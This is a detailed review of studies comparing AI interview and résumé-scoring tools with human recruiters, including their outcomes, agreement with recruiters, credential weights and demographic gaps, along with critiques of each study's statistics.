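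AI scoring doesn't seem to be the main thing that deters applicants from completing recorded interviews. Avery and colleagues told half of the applicants in the recorded format that AI would assess them and the other half that people would. Completion was three percentage points lower among those told it would be AI, which could be due to chance. In a separate experiment, they asked 606 people with relevant skills to imagine an invitation to either a recorded or a live interview. Those who imagined a recorded interview thought the employer had invited a larger share of applicants (35% against 21%) and rated the process less fair (6.6 against 7.8 out of 10).

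### When software asks the questions

Jabarian and Henkel studied job interviews in partnership with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that fills entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines for large American and European companies. The firm received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, of which 67,056 were eligible. It randomly assigned about 60% of the eligible applications to an AI voice agent and 20% to a recruiter, and let the remaining 20% of applicants choose between them.

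The voice agent and the recruiters followed the same guide, with up to 14 topics and room for follow-up questions. At the start of each call, the agent told the applicant that it was an AI and that a person would make the decision. Applicants who completed the interview then took a language and analytical test. For AI-led and recruiter-led interviews alike, a recruiter reviewed the interview and the test results and decided whether to make an offer.

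| Share of all applicants in the group | Recruiter held interview | AI held interview | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

Zhao and Wei highlight the experiment because its evidence on outcomes is unusually direct. The results surprised the firm's recruiters, 61% of whom had expected the AI's interviews to be worse.

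Among people who started work, 82% were still there a month later, whether a recruiter (626 of 763) or an AI tool (2,172 of 2,653) had interviewed them. The gain in the last row came from more offers and more people turning up for the job after AI interviews. Chicago Booth Review reports that retention was 6% higher after AI interviews among those who accepted an offer and started work, but that figure covers everyone who accepted, including those who never started.

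Equal retention still counts in favor of the AI interviews, because the additional hires would probably have left sooner if recruiters had simply become more lenient. The revised paper, *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), also reports no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

The AI may have produced extra offers partly because its interviews covered more topics. In the transcripts, its interviews covered a median of nine topics and the recruiters' covered five, partly because recruiters more often ended a call early when an applicant didn't meet a requirement. When recruiters held the interviews, applicants who covered more topics got more offers, though this link largely disappeared once Jabarian and Henkel controlled for test scores and other factors. In 5% of the voice agent's interviews, the applicant refused to continue with an AI, and in 7% the system failed.

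Another possible explanation is that some of the effect comes from separating interviewing from judging, whoever does the interviewing. Recruiters who held an interview also judged it themselves, whereas those who reviewed an AI interview had taken no part in it. Having recruiters review one another's interviews would test this.

Recruiters also apparently trusted interviews less when they hadn't conducted them. At the firm's walk-in sites, they scored the AI's interviews slightly higher than those held by recruiters, averaging 2.01 against 1.90 on a three-point scale, but relied on those scores less. An interview score one standard deviation higher went with a 9.1-percentage-point higher chance of an offer when a recruiter had conducted the interview, but only 4.4 points when the AI had. Recruiters relied more on the language test after AI interviews, where a score one standard deviation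 higher went with a 13.6-point higher chance of an offer, compared with 10.8 points after recruiter interviews.

Among applicants given the choice, 78% picked the AI. They had lower test scores on average than those who picked a recruiter, so comparing applicants by the interviewer they chose would have made the AI look worse than it was. The study's random assignment avoided this bias. In a follow-up survey, 3.3% of those interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by a recruiter. That result is based on 84 reports and a 14% response rate, and it measures applicants' impressions, not women's chances of an offer. After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory position at the firm.

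### An interview report alongside the résumé

Aka and colleagues studied a pipeline in which AI interviews candidates and rates their answers, but a recruiter still draws up the shortlist. The tool belongs to micro1, a recruitment platform, and two of the four authors are affiliated with the company. The tool interviews candidates for 30 to 40 minutes, with follow-up questions and a short coding task, then rates each skill on a four-step scale from "Not Familiar" to "Senior". A hiring manager then interviews the finalists and passes or fails them without knowing which process produced the shortlist.

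In one experiment, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs all completed an AI interview. Aka and colleagues then randomly assigned them to recruiters who saw only résumés and résumé scores or to recruiters who also saw the AI's report. Among finalists whose recruiters saw the report, 46% passed the hiring manager's interview, compared with 29% of the other finalists. The 95% confidence interval for this 17.5-point difference is wide, from about 1 to 34 points, because there were only 140 finalists.

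The other experiment tested the AI interview in a live search for a junior web developer with 34,493 applicants. The hiring manager passed 19 of the 35 finalists from the AI-assisted process and 12 of the 35 from the conventional one. This difference of 20 percentage points could be due to chance, as its interval runs from about −3 to 43. The AI-assisted group also began with almost three times as many applicants, which Aka and colleagues estimate could account for up to 4.5 of the 20 points.

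The report changed which kinds of candidates went forward. In the experiment with four jobs, finalists chosen with it had résumé scores 5.6 points lower on a 100-point scale than those chosen without it, but were more likely to have at least mid-level ratings on every skill tested. In the web developer search, finalists chosen with the report had résumé scores 2.9 points lower. Aka and colleagues also ranked the applicants in that search who had completed the AI interview, first by résumé score and then by AI score. The third who rose most in the AI ranking averaged 2.7 years of experience and a résumé score of 72, while the third who fell most averaged 5.6 years and a score of 98. Some of the gap in résumé scores is automatic, since a person near the top of the résumé ranking can hardly move up, so the lower résumé scores of the actual finalists are better evidence of the shift.

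These results don't show that AI judges candidates better than recruiters do. In the résumé-screening experiments, models and recruiters had much the same information, but here only one group of recruiters had an interview to go on. Recruiters can't tell from a résumé alone whether its claims are true. In the web developer search, about 21% of those who completed the AI interview had listed a required skill in which the tool found no proficiency. An independent developer who reviewed 60 transcripts agreed with the tool on 96% of these skill judgments, so most of the mismatches are probably real. A human interviewer asking the same questions might have caught them too, at a much higher cost to the employer.

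The AI's ratings were most useful for junior jobs. Aka and colleagues trained models on the platform's past records to predict who would pass the final interview. They measured accuracy as the probability that a model ranks a random candidate who passed above a random one who failed, where 0.5 is chance. Adding the AI's ratings raised this from 0.62 to 0.79 for junior roles and from 0.78 to 0.86 for other roles. Their experiments covered mainly junior technical jobs, so the gains for other jobs are likely to be smaller.

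Three-quarters of the applicants invited to the AI interview in the web developer search never completed it. Five months later, 21% of those who had completed it and failed reported a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 16% of those who hadn't completed it. Since both groups had missed out on this job, Aka and colleagues suspect that finishing the interview is partly a sign of motivation to find work. This is also a reason for caution about Avery and colleagues' LinkedIn results, because a score that reflects motivation would predict a new job whether or not the applicant was good at the work. The interview also shifts much of the work of screening to applicants. Aka and colleagues estimate that each hour it saved recruiters took about 53 hours of applicants' time.

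## Where do language models and people disagree about the same résumés?

In the interview studies, the software and the recruiters often had different information. With résumés, it's easier to give a language model and a person the same text, ask each for a score and a reason, and see where they disagree. In the most detailed study, much of the disagreement came from a scoring rule that only the people knew.

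### The same 736 résumés

*Human and LLM-Based Resume Matching* (Vaishampayan, Leary and colleagues, 2025) used 736 real résumés from applicants for 20 openings for project managers, accountants, salespeople and engineers. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and human raters scored each résumé from 1 to 5 on work experience, skills, education and certifications.

The human raters were eight computer science and psychology students, not recruiters. Four of them rated each résumé, and the researchers averaged their scores. As a check, three practitioners with some recruiting experience (a project estimator, a software engineer and a sales executive) rated 60 of the résumés. On each of the four credentials, their ratings correlated with the students' at about 0.87 or higher. This is reassuring, but the students had already learned from the practitioners' reasoning, and the check left out the accountants.

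The students also met to agree on how to apply the scale to each job, and their kappa was 0.79. Working recruiters may agree much less. HRreview's *Research finds that recruiters are not consistent when reviewing resumes* reports an average kappa of 0.49 between recruiters, though Kickresume, a résumé company, promoted the study. Vaishampayan and colleagues may therefore have compared GPT-4 with a panel whose members agreed more than recruiters usually do.

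| Credential | Correlation between GPT-4 and students | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Work experience | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Education | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Skills | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Certifications | 0.34 | 0.04 |

The paper concludes that there was no agreement on any of the four credentials. That is about right for skills and certifications but too strong for work experience, where kappa shows some agreement beyond chance.

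GPT-4 was more lenient on skills than the students were, which lowers kappa but not the correlation. This is why skills had a kappa near zero but a correlation of 0.38. GPT-4 was stricter than the students on certifications, and the results varied a lot by job, with a correlation of 0.57 for engineers and 0.08 for salespeople.

### A scoring rule the model never received

The researchers read the cases where GPT-4's and the students' scores differed by at least two points, and sorted them by cause. Of the 595 causes they recorded, 415 were differences in scoring criteria, and 170 of those concerned certifications.

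In a typical case, the job required no certificate and the applicant had none. The students gave a 3 and GPT-4 gave a 1. Both scores make sense given the instructions. On the students' scale, described in Vaishampayan and Brown's poster, also titled *Human and LLM-Based Resume Matching*, 3 means "Meets minimum requirements", and an applicant with no certificates meets the requirements of a job that asks for none. GPT-4 was told to score from 1 to 5 and "be strict in rating", with no explanation of what the numbers meant. It also had to give a single score for certifications and extracurricular activities together, while the students rated certifications alone.

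This misunderstanding could still change who gets the job. Suppose another applicant has a useful certificate that both GPT-4 and the students rate 4. The certificate then adds one point to the students' rating (4 instead of 3) but three points to GPT-4's (4 instead of 1). If the employer adds up the four ratings, GPT-4's scores would strongly favour people with certificates that the job doesn't require.

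Vaishampayan and colleagues then tried three more detailed prompts on 198 résumés with large disagreements. The first stated the scoring criteria, the second also broke the task into steps, and the third added an example of a human rating. The table shows how many of the 198 ratings matched the students' exactly.

| Prompt | Work experience | Education | Skills | Certifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
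| Original | 65 | 62 | 42 | 34 |
| With criteria | 70 | 102 | 47 | 108 |
| With criteria and steps | 60 | 110 | 45 | 119 |
| With criteria, steps and an example | 68 | 88 | 57 | 122 |

Exact matches on certifications rose from 34 to 122, and 74 of the 88 extra matches came from stating the criteria. Much of the apparent disagreement about certifications therefore came from leaving the criteria out of the instructions.

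A second run with the old prompt would probably have agreed more closely with the students on some of these résumés, because GPT-4's scores vary a little from run to run and the researchers had picked résumés on which the first run disagreed with the students. But if that explained most of the gain, matches on skills should also have risen sharply, and they hardly rose.

The disagreement over skills is harder to explain. Even the best prompt matched the students on only 57 of 198 résumés, and GPT-4 had been lenient on skills despite being told to be strict.

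### Misreadings and matters of judgment

In 109 cases, GPT-4 and the students disagreed about whether something on the résumé was relevant or good enough. One applicant for a project manager job at a construction company had an OSHA-10 certificate, which covers construction safety. A student rated the applicant's certifications 4, surely correctly, but GPT-4 gave them a 2 on the grounds that the certificate was unrelated to the job.

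In another 35 cases, 23 of them about skills, GPT-4 misread the job's requirements or how the résumé met them. One job required a bachelor's degree, but GPT-4 rated applicants as if it required only a high school education. An error like this affects everyone who applies for the job, and it would be easy to miss in a list of scores.

GPT-4 also gave credit for things the résumé didn't state. One job required proficiency in Word and Excel, and GPT-4 gave an applicant a 4 for skills because they had spent five years as a project manager. The students scored the applicant lower, but they may have been too strict, since a recruiter might well assume that someone with that experience can use Excel. In five cases GPT-4 wrongly ignored certificates that applicants had listed under another heading, such as education.

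The researchers had categories for several kinds of GPT-4 error but none for errors by the students, so these counts don't show who made more mistakes.

GPT-4 Turbo is also well out of date. Newer models probably misread fewer job requirements, but even a much better model would need someone to specify that 3 means "meets minimum requirements."

### Group gaps of unknown direction

Vaishampayan and colleagues also measured gaps between demographic groups in the original ratings. For each of four credentials, they compared Asian, African American, Hispanic or Latino, and multiracial applicants with white applicants, and men with women. GPT-4's ratings had the larger gap in 11 of the 20 comparisons, and the students' ratings had the larger gap in nine.

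Only three comparisons had two 95% confidence intervals that did not overlap. The table shows these gaps as Cohen's d, with the intervals in brackets.

| Groups and credential | GPT-4 | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Asian and white applicants, work experience | 0.33 (0.12 to 0.54) | 0.77 (0.55 to 0.98) |
| Asian and white applicants, certifications | 0.13 (−0.08 to 0.34) | 0.56 (0.35 to 0.78) |
| Men and women, certifications | 0.38 (0.24 to 0.53) | 0.03 (−0.12 to 0.17) |

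The researchers conclude that GPT-4's scores differed between groups no more than people's did, but they don't report which group scored higher. All 40 gaps appear as positive numbers, so they are probably absolute values. A reader can't tell, for example, whether GPT-4's certification scores favoured men or women.

Without the directions of the gaps, it is also impossible to tell how far GPT-4 and the students differed. On work experience, for example, the gender gap was 0.36 for GPT-4 and 0.14 for the students. The difference is 0.22 if both favoured the same gender and 0.50 if they favoured different ones.

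Checking whether the intervals overlap is also a poor test here, because it treats the two sets of ratings as if they were for different applicants, when GPT-4 and the students rated the same résumés. If the women in the sample happened to have unusually strong résumés, that would affect both gaps, and much of the effect would cancel out when comparing them. A direct test of the difference between the gaps might therefore have found more than three.

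GPT-4's gender gap on certifications may come from the missing scoring rule. Under the original prompt, any certificate could earn three points instead of one, which would magnify any difference in how often men and women listed certificates. Measuring the gaps again with the better prompts would have tested this. Even then, the gaps wouldn't show bias, because the groups differed in qualifications and in the jobs they applied for.

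### Experienced recruiters spread their scores more

*Signal or Noise?* (Varshney and Ganuthula, 2025) compared three language models (Claude, GPT and Gemini, in unnamed versions) with three recruitment professionals with six to ten years of experience. They scored résumés out of 100 for an associate product manager job in India. In some rounds they scored ten different résumés, and in others ten copies of the same one. The instructions described the employer as a multinational, as a start-up or not at all.

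The professionals' scores were more spread out than the models', with standard deviations of 8.2 to 25.3 points against 7.0 to 15.5. Avery and colleagues found the reverse for interviews, where recruiters' ratings were more tightly bunched than the AI tool's. The spread of scores may depend more on the scoring method than on whether a person or a machine does the scoring. The interview recruiters used a shared rubric and a five-point scale, while each of these professionals devised their own marking scheme out of 100.

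This evidence is weak, however. One of the three professionals gave every candidate a zero in some of the later rounds, which the researchers suggest may have been due to fatigue. The statistics also contain errors. For the ten different résumés with the start-up description, the researchers conclude that the three models' average scores didn't differ significantly (p = 0.344). But their test result, F(2, 27) = 3.83, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.034, which would be significant at the usual 5% level.

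The professionals mostly gave lower scores than the models. On the ten different résumés, the professionals averaged 47.5, 65.8 and 41.3 points, while the models' averages ranged from 58.5 to 76.0 when they had the full job description. But when everyone scored copies of one résumé with no description of the employer, two of the professionals averaged 60.0 and 62.5, higher than GPT's 50.5. These figures come from Varshney and Ganuthula's own paper and contradict its statement that the professionals scored lower in every condition.

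Strictness matters if the employer uses a fixed pass mark, but not if it takes the best three of ten. An employer taking the best three would need to know whether the models and the professionals ranked candidates in the same order. The researchers planned to correlate the scores but don't report the results, so their study can't show whether the models and the professionals would have chosen different people.

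GPT's scores also changed a lot with the instructions. When the researchers added a description of the multinational, GPT's average for the repeated résumé rose from 50.5 to 76.1, which they interpret as a sensible response to context. But the same description lowered its average for the ten different résumés from 64.3 to 58.5, so the changes don't seem to reflect a consistent standard for what a multinational wants. Cutting the job description down to its essentials raised the average for the ten résumés from 64.3 to 82.9. An employer with a pass mark of 70 could let through many more applicants just by shortening the job description.

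The models' and professionals' explanations of how they divided the 100 points also differed. When GPT had no description of the employer, its explanation assigned 30% to work experience and 20% to education. Claude's also assigned about 20% to education. One professional reported giving education 10%, and the schemes the researchers describe for the other two don't list it. These explanations may not match the weights credentials actually had in the scores.

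### Why some studies report closer agreement

Other studies report much higher agreement, partly because of how they measure it. In *AI Hiring with LLMs*, Lo, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had HR professionals give 105 anonymized résumés, mostly for HR jobs, a score out of 10. They compared these scores with those from two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Each model worked either from a single prompt or as part of a pipeline that extracted the facts from the résumé, looked up hiring criteria for the job, scored the applicant and wrote feedback. The scores from the best version, the pipeline with DeepSeek-V3, had a correlation of 0.84 with the HR professionals' scores.

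But that figure covers only the résumés that the HR professionals had scored in the top or bottom 10%, about 21 of the 105. Leaving out the middle raises the correlation, because it's easier to agree on very strong and very weak résumés than on those in between. When Lo and colleagues included the top and bottom 15%, the correlation fell to 0.75, and with the top and bottom 20% it fell to 0.70.

The paper doesn't give a correlation for all 105 résumés, but if the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.70 among the top and bottom 20% corresponds to about 0.55 for everyone. This estimate is close to the 0.57 that Vaishampayan and colleagues found for work experience. It is also more useful to employers than the 0.70, because the difficult screening decisions are usually about people in the middle.

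The study also can't show that AI outperforms people, because it treats the HR professionals' scores as correct. Lo and colleagues report that their pipeline outperformed the same models given a single prompt, reducing DeepSeek-V3's average error from 1.08 to 0.90 points and GPT-4o's from 1.26 to 1.05. They describe its performance relative to people only as "comparable".

Agreement can be even higher if recruiters see the tool's answer before giving their own. *Building Interpretable Feature Representations for Resume-Vacancy Matching by Distilling Production LLM Signals* (2026) reports that a tool in commercial use matched recruiters' recorded ratings in 888 of 927 cases, or 96%. Agreement was lowest on whether a candidate's seniority suited the job, at 86 of 120 cases. But the recruiters saw the tool's rating first and could simply confirm it, and they gave feedback only on selected candidates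 and features. The researchers would have to hide the tool's rating from some recruiters to find out how often they would reach the same answer on their own.

### Predicting who gets an interview

*RecruitBench*, a newer benchmark by Sood, uses real interview decisions instead of human ratings. It covers 1,594 candidates whom professional recruiters found and put forward for 18 jobs at start-ups. The hiring teams chose 496 of them (31%) for an interview, and the task is to predict which ones.

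The main measure of accuracy is AUC ("area under the curve"), which Aka and colleagues also used for their models. Here it is the probability that a model ranks a random candidate who got an interview above a random one who didn't. The table shows the results for 470 test candidates.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 0.545 |
| GPT-5.2 with a plain prompt | 0.620 |
| GPT-5.2 with similar candidates who had been accepted | 0.630 |
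| GPT-5.2 with the hiring manager's preferences | 0.660 |
| GPT-5.2 with both | 0.685 |

Even with the best version of the prompt, the wrong candidate ranks higher in almost a third of pairs. With so few test candidates, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 0.055, so the small differences between versions could be due to chance. GPT-5.2's lead over keyword matching is much clearer, at least with both additions.

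Sood took the hiring manager's preferences from a transcript of a conversation about what the manager wanted in a candidate. These preferences helped the model more than examples of past successes did. As in the certification study, the model came closer to people's decisions when it was told what they were looking for.

Newer models have superseded GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and the more recent GPT-5.2, so a current model might score higher on the benchmark. The highest achievable score is probably still well below 1, because hiring teams also respond to things that aren't in the résumé or the job description, such as company politics.

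Language models did better in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, a study by the recruitment software company Eightfold. On about 10,000 pairs of candidates and jobs, their AUCs ranged from 0.74 to 0.77, and Eightfold's trained screening model reached 0.85. Part of the difference from RecruitBench may come from the mix of candidates. Adding 1,098 plainly unsuitable people to RecruitBench would double the number of rejected candidates. If the model ranked all of them below everyone who got an interview, its AUC would rise from 0.685 to about 0.84, though it would be no better at choosing between good candidates.

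RecruitBench doesn't include a score for recruiters, so it can't show whether GPT-5.2 predicts interviews better than they do. Recruiters had put forward every candidate in the data, so their decisions don't distinguish the candidates who got interviews from those who didn't. For a fair comparison, recruiters would have to rank the same 470 candidates without knowing whom the hiring teams had chosen.

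## How much weight does each credential carry with a language model, and with a recruiter?

Credentials tend to appear together on real résumés, which makes it hard to measure the weight of any one of them. In a factorial experiment, researchers write fictional profiles in which each attribute varies independently, so that candidates with master's degrees have no more experience on average than those without. A full factorial design includes every possible combination of attributes.

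### From scores to weights

The smallest such experiment has two attributes and four profiles. The scores here are invented.

| | One year of experience | Five years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| Master's degree | 4.2 | 6.6 |

The master's degree adds 0.2 points in both columns, so its weight is 0.2. The four extra years of experience add 2.4 points in both rows. If the bottom right score were 7.0, the degree would add 0.2 points for a beginner and 0.6 for an experienced person. Its average weight would then be 0.4, and the two attributes would interact, meaning the weight of one would depend on the other.

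With more attributes, researchers estimate all the weights at once with a regression:

scoreᵢⱼ = α + Σₖ βₖxᵢₖ + Σₙ γₙmᵢⱼₙ + εᵢⱼ

Here i is a profile and j is a job. α is the score of a reference candidate who fits the job perfectly. Each x is a fact about the candidate alone, such as having a bachelor's degree, and equals 1 if it applies and 0 if it doesn't. Each m is coded the same way but describes the fit between candidate and job, such as having less experience than the job requires. The weights are β and γ, and ε is the part of the score that the weighted sum doesn't explain. Because the attributes vary independently, each weight is the difference between the average scores of profiles with and without that attribute.

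### What Gemini rewarded in a freelancer

In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) ran a large experiment of this kind on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They work for Malt, a European freelance marketplace that uses the model. They invented 10,800 profiles of web developers in France, varying skills, experience, day rate, working arrangements, past employers, degree, first name and platform reputation. The attribute values they list would make 21,600 combinations, twice as many, and they don't explain the difference.

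The researchers paired each profile with all 16 project briefs, which made 172,800 pairs. Every brief described the same six-month project, which paid €400 a day and required five years of experience. The briefs differed only in the client's first name, the company's size, whether the work was full-time, and whether it could be done remotely. For each pair, Gemini estimated the probability of hiring on a scale from 0 to 10 and wrote a short justification. The researchers ran every pair three times and averaged the three scores. Across all pairs, these averages had a mean of 6.5 and a standard deviation of 1.3.

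The reference candidate was a man with a European name, a master's degree, a strong reputation on the platform and a perfect match with the brief. The table shows how changing one attribute affected the score.

| Difference from the reference candidate | Change in score |
|---|---|
| One year of experience instead of five | −2.25 |
| No reputation on the platform | −1.2 |
| Distant technical skills | −0.7 |
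| Only one past project on the platform | −0.56 |
| Prefers remote work when the brief requires on-site work | −0.5 |
| Day rate above or below €400 | −0.3 to −0.6 |
| Closely related technical skills | −0.3 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of master's | −0.06 |
| Nine years of experience instead of five | +0.07 |
| Woman's European name | +0.002 (not significant) |
| Man's Arabic name | +0.001 (not significant) |

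The weighted sum explains 90% of the variation in Gemini's scores. A more flexible model that allows for interactions explains 93%, so Gemini's scoring was close to simple addition. A newcomer with one year of experience and no record on the platform loses almost 3.5 points, a large penalty given that all the scores fell between 3 and 9.

The size of a weight depends on the gap between the levels compared, so these results don't show that experience matters to Gemini almost 40 times as much as education. One year of experience instead of the five required is a serious shortfall, whereas the brief didn't ask for a master's degree. A profile with four years of experience might have lost very little, and one with no degree might have lost a lot, but the experiment included neither.

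The oddest result is that Gemini gave lower scores to developers who charged €300 a day instead of €400, although clients might be expected to welcome a lower rate. One of its justifications was that a low rate "may indicate limited experience". Yet each profile stated the person's experience, and in this experiment low rates were no more common among beginners than among veterans. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that a freelancer might charge less as a strategy or because they urgently need work. But Gemini's task was to estimate the chance of being hired, so if real clients distrust developers with low rates, a lower score could be accurate and still be unfair to the developer.

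The weights also changed with the brief. Gemini penalized inexperience more heavily when the client was a large company or the work was full-time. For remote projects, it gave more weight to skills, experience and reputation. The client's gender made no significant difference.

### The same shortfall for different groups

An average name effect of zero could hide differences that cancel out. To look for them, Hoffmann and colleagues added interactions to the regression. For one shortfall and one group, the equation becomes:

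score = α + θG + βx + λxG

G is 1 for members of the group, and x is 1 for profiles with the shortfall. The penalty for the shortfall is β + λ for members of the group and β for everyone else. The remaining term, θ, is the group's advantage or disadvantage among profiles without the shortfall.

For men with Arabic names, θ was −0.026. They lost 0.071 fewer points than men with European names for having too little experience, and 0.068 more points for having no reputation on the platform. Adding these up gives the following changes from the reference candidate's score.

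| Shortfall | European name | Arabic name |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.03 |
| Too little experience | −2.25 | −2.20 |
| No reputation | −1.19 | −1.28 |
| Both | −3.43 | −3.46 |

The largest difference between the columns was 0.09 points, or about 7% of a standard deviation. Other interactions were of similar size or smaller. Women lost fewer points than men for inexperience and for charging too much, but more for charging too little. People with bachelor's degrees lost 0.066 fewer points for inexperience than those with master's degrees.

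Hoffmann and colleagues describe these results in much stronger terms. They write that Gemini applies "fundamentally different evaluation criteria" to women and that such differences may amplify inequality. They also conclude that weak signals, such as a partial skill match, hurt minority candidates more. But the penalty for distant skills was slightly smaller for men with Arabic names than for other men.

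An average difference of 0.07 points can still matter to some applicants. It could mean that seven profiles in 100 lose a whole point and the rest lose nothing, and an employer with hundreds of similar applicants might reject the ones that lost a point. The figures are a reason to look for such cases, but they don't show that Gemini used a different standard for each group.

It is also unclear how many of the interactions are real. The researchers grouped their standard errors by brief because scores for the same brief are related, but there are only 16 briefs, and these standard errors tend to be too small when there are few groups. The 16 briefs are all versions of one project, so even accurate standard errors wouldn't show how much the weights vary between projects.

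### Ranking, and a different job

Employers often need to choose between candidates rather than score each one separately, so Hoffmann and colleagues also had Gemini rank random sets of three profiles for the same brief. Skills became by far the most important attribute, while experience and reputation mattered much less. Names, degrees and past employers mattered more than they had in the scoring task.

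The researchers warn that ranking may amplify biases that look negligible in scores. This is plausible, because a small preference can decide the order of two nearly equal candidates. But they report each weight only as a share of the total, ignoring its sign. If the weight of experience falls from 2 points to 1 and nothing else changes, every other attribute's share rises. Without the signs, readers also can't tell whether the names that gained importance helped or hurt candidates. The ranking prompt printed in the paper doesn't help interpret the results, because it repeats the scoring prompt and asks for a score for one profile.

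The near-zero name effects don't hold for every occupation. When the researchers repeated the scoring experiment with writers of search-optimized web content, profiles with women's names scored significantly lower on average and those with Arabic names slightly higher. Most freelancers in this field are women, while about 90% of the developers have men's names, so Gemini wasn't simply favouring the more common gender in each job.

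These results all come from one inexpensive model, prompted in French with one set of instructions. Testing more models is feasible, since *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) covered 29 models and 177 occupations. The more important gap for a comparison with recruiters is that Hoffmann and colleagues didn't have any people rate their profiles.

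### How to get honest weights from employers

Hoffmann and colleagues suggest filling that gap with a method called incentivized résumé rating. People rating made-up candidates have little reason to take care and may give answers that make themselves look good. Researchers can avoid this by sending fictitious applications to real employers, as in a correspondence study, but that deceives the employers and wastes their time. It also usually shows only whether an employer replied, and an employer may ignore a strong applicant because it expects them to turn the job down.

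Kessler, Low and Sullivan (2019), in *Incentivized Resume Rating*, told employers that the résumés were hypothetical but gave them a reason to answer honestly. The 72 employers, who all hired University of Pennsylvania graduates, rated 40 résumés each. In return, each employer received only the résumés of ten real students, chosen to match the preferences shown in their ratings, so careless answers would have led to worse matches. For each résumé, employers rated from 1 to 10 how interested they were in hiring the person, assuming the person would accept, and separately how likely the person was to accept.

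| Change in the résumé | Change in hiring interest |
|---|---|
| Grade average one point higher, such as 4.0 instead of 3.0 | +2.2 |
| Internship at a prestigious firm instead of an ordinary one | +0.9 |
| Second internship, instead of nothing, the summer before | +0.5 |
| Job such as barista or cashier, instead of nothing, that summer | +0.15 (not significant) |
| Four extra technical skills | −0.07 (not significant) |

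Students who need to earn money over the summer are at a disadvantage, because an unpaid internship raises an employer's interest and a paid café job doesn't detectably do so.

Names had no significant effect on average. But employers looking for science, engineering and mathematics graduates rated white women and non-white men about half a point lower than white men with equivalent résumés, a gap as large as the gain from a second internship. The evidence is limited because this group had only 21 employers and non-white women had no clear penalty. After correction for testing two groups of employers, the result for non-white men is significant only at the 10% level. The employers also gave white women less credit than white men for a prestigious internship, the same type of interaction that Hoffmann and colleagues looked for in Gemini.

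The two tables don't show that technical skills carry weight with Gemini but not with employers. Gemini's brief required a particular set of programming tools, whereas Kessler and colleagues added programming languages and statistical software at random to new graduates' résumés, whether or not the job called for them. Grade average, the strongest credential in their study, doesn't appear in the freelancers' profiles.

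The credentials and names explained only 13% of the variation in employers' ratings, compared with 90% for Gemini. Some of this difference is expected because Kessler and colleagues combined ratings from 72 people with different jobs to fill, while Hoffmann and colleagues tested one model on one project. The share rose to 48% when Kessler and colleagues accounted for some employers being more generous than others and for a few smaller factors. A separate regression for each recruiter would be a fairer comparison with a single model.

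If recruiters were added to the Gemini experiment and rated 40 profiles each, it would take 4,320 of them to cover all 172,800 pairs, so each would have to rate a random sample. That would be enough to estimate the large weights, but not the small interactions. With 72 employers, Kessler and colleagues had standard errors of about 0.1 points for the effects of names, which is larger than any interaction reported for Gemini. The recruiters would also have to answer the same question as the model. Gemini estimated the probability of hiring, which could include the chance that the freelancer would refuse, whereas Kessler and colleagues deliberately kept that chance separate.

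The made-up candidates also have to suit the job. When Kessler and colleagues tried to repeat their study at the University of Pittsburgh, employers immediately ruled out many résumés because the student had the wrong major. The other credentials on those résumés then hardly affected the ratings, so their weights looked much smaller.

### What AI skills are worth to people who hire

*AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (Stephany, Teutloff and Leone, 2026), a study funded by Microsoft's AI Economy Institute, provides more recent evidence on how people weigh credentials. In August and September 2025, the researchers recruited 1,725 people with hiring experience through an online survey platform. They included team leads and line managers as well as HR specialists, so not all were recruiters. Each participant compared 10 to 15 pairs of made-up CVs and chose one person from each pair to interview.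 The jobs were office assistant, graphic designer and software engineer.

Participants chose candidates with an AI certificate from a technology company over otherwise equal rivals without AI skills about 62% of the time, and those with a university certificate about 61% of the time. If AI skills made no difference, both figures would be 50%. Candidates who listed AI skills without a certificate were chosen nearly as often. The advantage was largest for software engineers, while graphic designers gained almost nothing from listing AI skills without a certificate. Among participants choosing designers, 44% wrote negative comments about AI skills, compared with 22% of those choosing software engineers.

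AI skills also helped older candidates. An office assistant aged about 60 won roughly 35% of the time against one aged about 32, but an AI certificate from a company or university raised that to about half. For older software engineers with these certificates, the paper gives 44% to 50% in one place and 50% to 55% in another, so it is unclear whether the certificates fully made up for age.

Stephany and colleagues emphasize office assistants without a bachelor's degree, whose chances of an invitation rose by up to 25 percentage points with a university certificate in AI. In their regression, the certificate multiplied the odds of an invitation by about 2.8, and merely claiming the same skills multiplied them by about 2.5. The margins of error are much larger than that difference, so the regression doesn't support their statement that the certificate clearly outweighed the claim. Among software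 engineers with a disadvantage, the claim had a larger estimated effect than any certificate.

The participants therefore gave certificates little extra weight, unlike GPT-4 when it rated real résumés without the students' scoring rule. But the two studies used different certificates and jobs. Stephany and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, only to write the CVs. They could have tested the difference by also having a language model choose between them.

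The weight of AI skills also depended on who was choosing. Participants who used AI daily or weekly chose software engineers with AI skills almost 75% of the time, while those who rarely used it showed a much weaker preference. A sample with more frequent AI users would have given AI skills more weight, so there is no single human weight to compare with a model's.

### Recruiters and a model with the same candidates

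No 2026 study appears to have given recruiters and language models the same factorial profiles and estimated the weights each applied. The closest is a 2025 experiment by Abril, Rangel and Zanoni, *Documenting Differences Between Humans and AI in High-Stakes Decisions*. They hired 277 freelance recruiters in Ecuador to fill ten vacancies, choosing between two made-up applicants for each. The applicants had similar education, experience and age, but in most pairs they differed in gender, sexual orientation or whether they had migrated from Venezuela.

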